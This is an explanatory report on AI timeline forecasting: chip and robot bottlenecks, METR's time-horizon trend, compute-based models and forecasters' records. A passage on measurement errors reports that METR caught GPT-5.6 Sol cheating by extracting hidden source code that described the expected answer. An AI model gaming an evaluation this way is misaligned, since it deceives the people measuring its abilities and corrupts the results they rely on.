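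Chip factories rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge beforehand because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's example is extreme, since AI could learn from the workers while they are still there. But learning on real machines takes time, and Reed expects many small difficulties to add years to automating TSMC's factories.

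Lee accepts that AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them all. This resembles Forethought's first stage. Lee thinks running a society this way would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole to do the last 1% of the work. Cotra thinks thousands could plausibly be enough.

Explosive growth doesn't require full self-sufficiency. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Even if Lee is right about the fifty years, the economy could grow explosively long before then. His doubts about reliability and repair are more relevant to the date of an industrial explosion, because they also apply to ordinary robots.

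### Estimating one technology at a time

Denain and Ho propose a way to make such arguments more precise in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They are responding to claims such as Cotra's that superhuman AI would probably develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Researchers have studied how capable AI might become, they argue, but have rarely worked out how hard particular technologies are to build. They suggest three steps:

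1. Choose one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward.
2. State what AI can do, how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers can then vary the assumptions in step 2 and see how the answer changes. For example, if making AI workers a hundred times faster barely shortens the time needed to develop nanotechnology, slow experiments are probably the bottleneck.

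Denain and Ho think this is more informative than forecasting GDP, because GDP reveals little about when a specific technology will arrive. They also call comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence, a criticism that applies to Forethought's third stage. Binder's solar design is the only public example they know of that resembles their proposal, though they would like similar studies to specify and vary the AI's abilities.

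One reply to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do is that researchers can start by considering a billion AI workers as good as top human experts. If those workers could build nanotechnology in a few years, more intelligent ones could too. If they couldn't, the debate could focus on which further abilities would make it possible.

Denain and Ho also point to past successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit they picked examples that suit their argument, and the examples show only that engineers can sometimes recognise a feasible technology decades ahead. The proposal's third step, estimating how long development will take, is harder, and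 neither calculation provided such an estimate. The method is therefore probably better for finding bottlenecks than for predicting dates.

### The growth path in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

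Despite the delay, the economy in the scenario described in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Output at the end of 2037 would be 48 times its level at the start of 2032. Two more doublings would make it 192 times, consistent with the roughly 200-fold growth in world output during the 2030s given in a footnote.

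A doubling every year is close to the limit that Binder calculates for current production methods. With delays and costlier mining included, an economy that reinvested everything would grow by about 80% a year, and one that consumed almost half its output would grow by about 38%. People in the scenario become far richer, so they presumably consume a good deal. Growth of 100% a year would therefore require better production methods than today's. The scenario seems to include such methods, because its governments cap growth at one doubling a year, which would be pointless if the economy couldn't grow faster.

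The date is harder to defend. On Binder's schedule, electricity generation would be growing by even 41% a year in 2032 only if AI that can do all cognitive work arrived by about 2028. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of all tasks. Reaching that share by 2032 would mean automating a large part of physical work in six years, and the industry made just 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. This might be possible if robot production kept doubling every six months and the robots soon became reliable, but neither is likely.

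GDP could also grow much more slowly than the production of physical goods because of Baumol's cost disease. Binder does not convert his results into GDP because automation would change prices so much.

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, calls the growth path absurd and expects an intense public backlash, noting that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. His objection is strong for 2032, when voters would have had little time to adjust to mass unemployment, but weaker for the late 2030s, because countries that allowed the robots would by then be much richer than those that didn't. Growth of 100% a year is physically plausible at some point after full automation, but 50% in 2032 is probably several years too early.

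## How forecasters turn limits into dates

A forecaster who expects a limit still has to estimate how many years of delay it will cause. Some forecasters extend a trend because they assume people will get around the next obstacle as they got around earlier ones. Others model chips, research staff and money separately, so they can slow the growth of one and see how far the date moves.

### The trend in time horizons

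Many forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

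*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) showed how to turn the trend into a date. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of one working month (about 167 hours). The table extends this example to METR's later estimates of the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Basis | Implied horizon in early September 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
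|---|---|---|---|
| 218 days | Kwa and colleagues' example | 5 hours | September 2029 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, new tasks | 19 hours | October 2027 |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, old tasks | 37 hours | April 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new tasks | 93 hours | November 2026 |

METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January. This lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. The third row has come closest so far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, has a horizon of about a work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

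The best argument for extending the trend line is that it already includes periods of shortage. In 2024, shortages of packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips, and a shortage of good text was probably reducing the gains from larger training runs. Companies expanded packaging and turned to reinforcement learning, and the horizon grew faster than before. A forecaster who added a year for each known obstacle would have been less accurate than one who ignored the obstacles.

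METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, so it doesn't fit an S-curve to the data. But the trend also depends on training compute, which companies increased four- to fivefold a year throughout the period. It can't show what will happen if money becomes scarce around 2028 and compute growth slows.

### How much measurement errors matter

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks, so the November estimate of a work week is more reliable than an estimate that long would have been in May. It still relies partly on estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

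Cheating makes some results hard to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a long-range forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting level. The next table shows the delay that several possible errors in the starting level would cause, assuming that the horizon doubles every four months.

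| Reason the relevant horizon may be shorter | Size of the gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the human times, central guess | 30% | 2 months |
| Errors in the human times, upper end | 60% | 5 months |
| Real research tasks at OpenAI | 33-fold | 20 months |
| Real research tasks at Google | 41-fold | 21 months |
| Using a computer by looking at the screen | 40- to 100-fold | 21–27 months |

The first two rows come from an analysis by METR (2026) of its most capable models, and the last comes from its review of the metric's limitations (METR (2026)). In that review, METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. The OpenAI and Google figures come from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and compares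 this with the much longer horizons that benchmark scores imply.

Even a hundredfold gap delays the date by only a little over two years if it stays constant. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. The slowdown is harder to see at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on its four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on its two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of the tasks they could complete at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. AI seems to become able to complete long tasks some of the time much sooner than it can complete short ones reliably.

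The date therefore depends on how much reliability a job needs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The people who set the human completion times had little background knowledge of each project, and an employee who knows a project well may need far less time to do the same work. Newsroom America reports that in November's tests of judgment, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

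### Three earlier models of compute

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) made computing power the main input. Cotra used biological reference points to estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020's algorithms. The lowest was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then forecast when a company could afford each amount, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

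In her forecast, the price of computing halved every two and a half years, and better algorithms halved the compute required every two to three years. The budget for the largest training run started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years until it reached an economic limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. With these figures, a tenfold increase in the compute required delays transformative AI by about two and a half years while the budget is still doubling, but by about four years once it reaches the limit.

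The budget turned out to be Cotra's weakest assumption. Her assumptions imply that training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year from 2025, far below the historical rate of four- to fivefold. In 2022, she moved her median forecast to about 2040.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, measured by their value, to being able to do all of them. The main parameter is how much more effective compute the last tasks require than the first 20%. Davidson's central estimate was 10,000 times as much, and his median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years.

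The effect of a limit is easy to calculate if research does not speed up. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and reaches 10,000 times its starting level in 3.7 years. If training compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the same increase takes 8.4 years. Davidson's full model gives a shorter takeoff because AI speeds up research as it learns more tasks, although bottlenecks reduce that effect.

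*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, adds investors who decide how much to spend on AI by comparing the cost with the expected returns. Its limits include adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand investment quickly. A user who thinks chip factories and power plants are hard to build quickly can raise these costs, which delays investment, automation and growth in the model. Epoch AI offers the model as a way to explore assumptions, so it doesn't have one central date to compare with Cotra's or Davidson's.

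### Time horizons when compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect METR's trend directly to compute. Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as companies run more experiments:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

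growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experiment compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, about 0.45 in their estimate, and r is the returns to research. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. Better algorithms don't offset the slowdown, because researchers need compute to find them. When Whitfill and colleagues also count research staff as an input and let staff numbers keep growing, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

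They checked the first equation on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same algorithms at several sizes. The horizon rose fairly steadily with compute over a 10,000-fold range, though it levelled off somewhat in the largest models. They don't consider this decisive.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because that horizon is shorter today and more of its doublings fall in the slow period. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays are much longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

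AI has progressed faster than these dates implied. It has already reached a one-week horizon, and at the present pace it would reach one month in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The horizon's doubling time has roughly halved since 2024, yet the computing capacity of the largest data centres has grown only moderately faster than before. Something besides compute growth must have contributed, probably reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues' rule may still describe the next few years, since a one-off gain from a new training method runs out. But they assume there is no software intelligence explosion, so their rule can't be evidence against one.

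The figures below illustrate the effect of that assumption and are not a forecast. Suppose AI has to go from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour horizon (about a working year), which takes about seven doublings. Suppose also that a doubling now takes four months and that compute and algorithms each contribute half of progress.

| What happens | Pace compared with today | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
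| Nothing changes | 1 | 28 months |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep their pace | 0.75 | 37 months |
| Compute growth halves, and algorithmic progress halves with it | 0.5 | 56 months |
| Compute growth halves, but AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 1.25 | 22 months |

The same slowdown in compute can thus delay the forecast date by nine months, delay it by more than two years, or be more than offset. Which of these happens depends on whether algorithms need ever more compute to improve, a question that is still unresolved for both experiments and scale-dependent methods.

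The effect of a limit also depends on when it arrives. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 2,000 hours in May 2028. If all progress slows to half its pace in January 2028, the date moves only to September 2028, because most of the doublings have already happened. A limit that arrives in 2028 therefore changes a forecast for that year only slightly, but it could add many years to a forecast for a much more demanding goal.

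### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for several stages of AI development. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later stage is expert-level AI, which matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

The group's first forecasts relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone shortens his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his preferred doubling time.

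In a later update, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. He puts uplift at 2 in mid-2026, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

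| Change to Kokotajlo's assumptions | Time from mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| An automated coder requires 32-fold uplift | 25 months |
| Each doubling takes ten months instead of five | 42 months |
| Uplift in mid-2026 was only 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 months |

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for each method and already had a view of the answer, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. The group acknowledges that its expectations could have biased its choices.

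Limits enter the full model in several places:

- Compute and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in later years. If an automated coder doesn't arrive soon, it may therefore take much longer, which stretches the late end of the forecast, as a reply in an AI Futures Project discussion explains.
- The model now includes the time a company needs to retrain its AI, which made takeoffs somewhat slower.
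- Eli Lifland expects a shortage of data to lengthen the time to an automated coder a little, and adds more time for mistakes in the model that nobody has noticed.
- Brendan Halstead suspects that research has more steps that must happen in sequence than the model includes. In a quarter of his simulations, he makes the step from automated coder to expert-level AI take at least six months.

Halstead also lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All the forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government restrictions or voluntary pauses, so anyone who expects those would forecast later dates.

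METR's study of Anthropic came out after this update and suggests earlier dates. Cotra uses the compute bottleneck to estimate how much AI is helping. If overall progress is twice as fast but training compute is not growing any faster, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress speeds up by only the square root of the gain in labour productivity, so research labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so she guesses that the gain is now about tenfold. If coding uplift were that high, Kokotajlo's formula would put an automated coder only about five months away.

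The estimate is too uncertain to rely on this heavily. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR's figure for the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If the acceleration is 1.4 and software contributed half of earlier progress, the first steps of Cotra's reasoning give about a threefold gain in labour instead of a four- to ninefold gain.

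### What the dates refer to

The next table compares forecasts of different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, listed its dates in July. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, his colleague at the time, compared their views in a 2025 Epoch AI podcast.

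| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI, which must also assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
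| Barnett | World or US growth above 5% for a couple of years | 2035–2040 |
| Barnett | Growth above 30% a year | about 2045 or slightly later |
| Erdil | AI that could do any remote job | about 2055 |
| Erdil | World or US growth above 5% for a couple of years | about 2060 |

The word AGI can cover almost this whole range. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may later date the creation of AGI to about that time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who use a much stricter definition, give 2050. They see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is their median date only if that happens. Including the other 20% moves the median beyond 2050.

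Forecasts of different events by the same person or group show how much the date depends on the event chosen. On Metaculus, about 1,800 people forecast the first event and 1,900 the second, and the harder tests make the date four years later. Barnett expected AI to be capable enough for 30% growth within 10 to 15 years, or perhaps sooner, but expected the growth itself in about 20 years. He was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would cause such growth. Economic bottlenecks and doubts about them therefore add roughly five to ten years to his date.

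Erdil and Barnett differ by 20 to 25 years on when economic growth will exceed 5%. Most of that gap comes from their disagreement over how soon AI will acquire ordinary practical abilities, and little of it comes from chips or power. Erdil put AI that could do any remote job 30 years away and faster growth about 35 years away, so limits after full remote automation add only about five years to his forecast.

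Erdil argued that AI was improving quickly at mathematics but slowly at adapting plans and carrying out simple tasks competently, citing a model that needed 72 hours to leave a cave in a Pokémon game. He expected these slower-improving skills to be hard for AI because evolution had refined them in everyone. In chess, by contrast, computers needed about 100,000 times as much effective compute to go from mid-level club player to world champion, a wide gap that suggests evolution never selected people for chess. The Pokémon example is now well over a year old, and AI agents have since taken on far longer tasks, but the weak results on judgment and reliability still give his argument some support.

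Kokotajlo and Lifland also give dates two years apart for the same event. The difference comes from their choice of parameters and from Lifland's allowance for data and unknown problems. The gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute is harder to break down by cause, because both the forecasters and the definitions differ. A shortage of chips or electricity does not explain a gap of decades in any of these comparisons. Forecasters who date an event to 2050 or later usually think that AI still lacks an important ability, or that the world will change slowly once AI has it.

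### How the forecasts have done

Predictions of a slowdown have had a poor record over the past few years. Villalobos and colleagues first expected a shortage of good training text before 2026, then moved the date to about 2028. In November 2023 Erdil expected leading AI companies to be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both reportedly reached that range by the summer of 2026. He also expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

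AI specialists made similar errors. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Kwa and colleagues did better with a forecast that included both a limit and an effect that would counteract it. They expected compute constraints to slow the growth of the horizon somewhat, but thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once its horizon reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. The horizon has now reached tens of hours, and METR finds that AI is speeding up research, although mostly as an assistant.

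Predictions of a singularity have done badly for much longer. I. J. Good's date passed long ago, and so did that of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Neither forecast was based on a measured trend, so their failure is weak evidence against METR's line, but it is a good reason to distrust confident dates.

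Kokotajlo has the most detailed recent forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" with what followed. He was right about much of the general course of AI, but he predicted two events too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in 2022, the export restrictions late in the year. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which did not appear.

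*AI 2027* then described an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that by the start of 2026 the group expected automated coding around the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The risk researcher Malcolm Murray attributed such delays to AI's uneven performance and the enormous inertia of the real world.

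The forecasts soon moved earlier. In April Kokotajlo brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's latest assessment is that progress is running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. The group expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but it has not done so, and AI companies' security is weaker than in the scenario.

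These records support using trend lines to forecast test scores, revenue and computing power a year or two ahead. They don't yet support using trend lines to forecast the automation of whole occupations or explosive growth, which no forecaster has observed. Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't shorten his timelines all at once if new evidence kept pushing them in the same direction. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to reveal a bias, but he had already gone from about 200 years for 30% growth, before he studied AI, to medians of 30 to 40 years for his main milestones. Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions, as expected if he weighs new evidence without a consistent bias.
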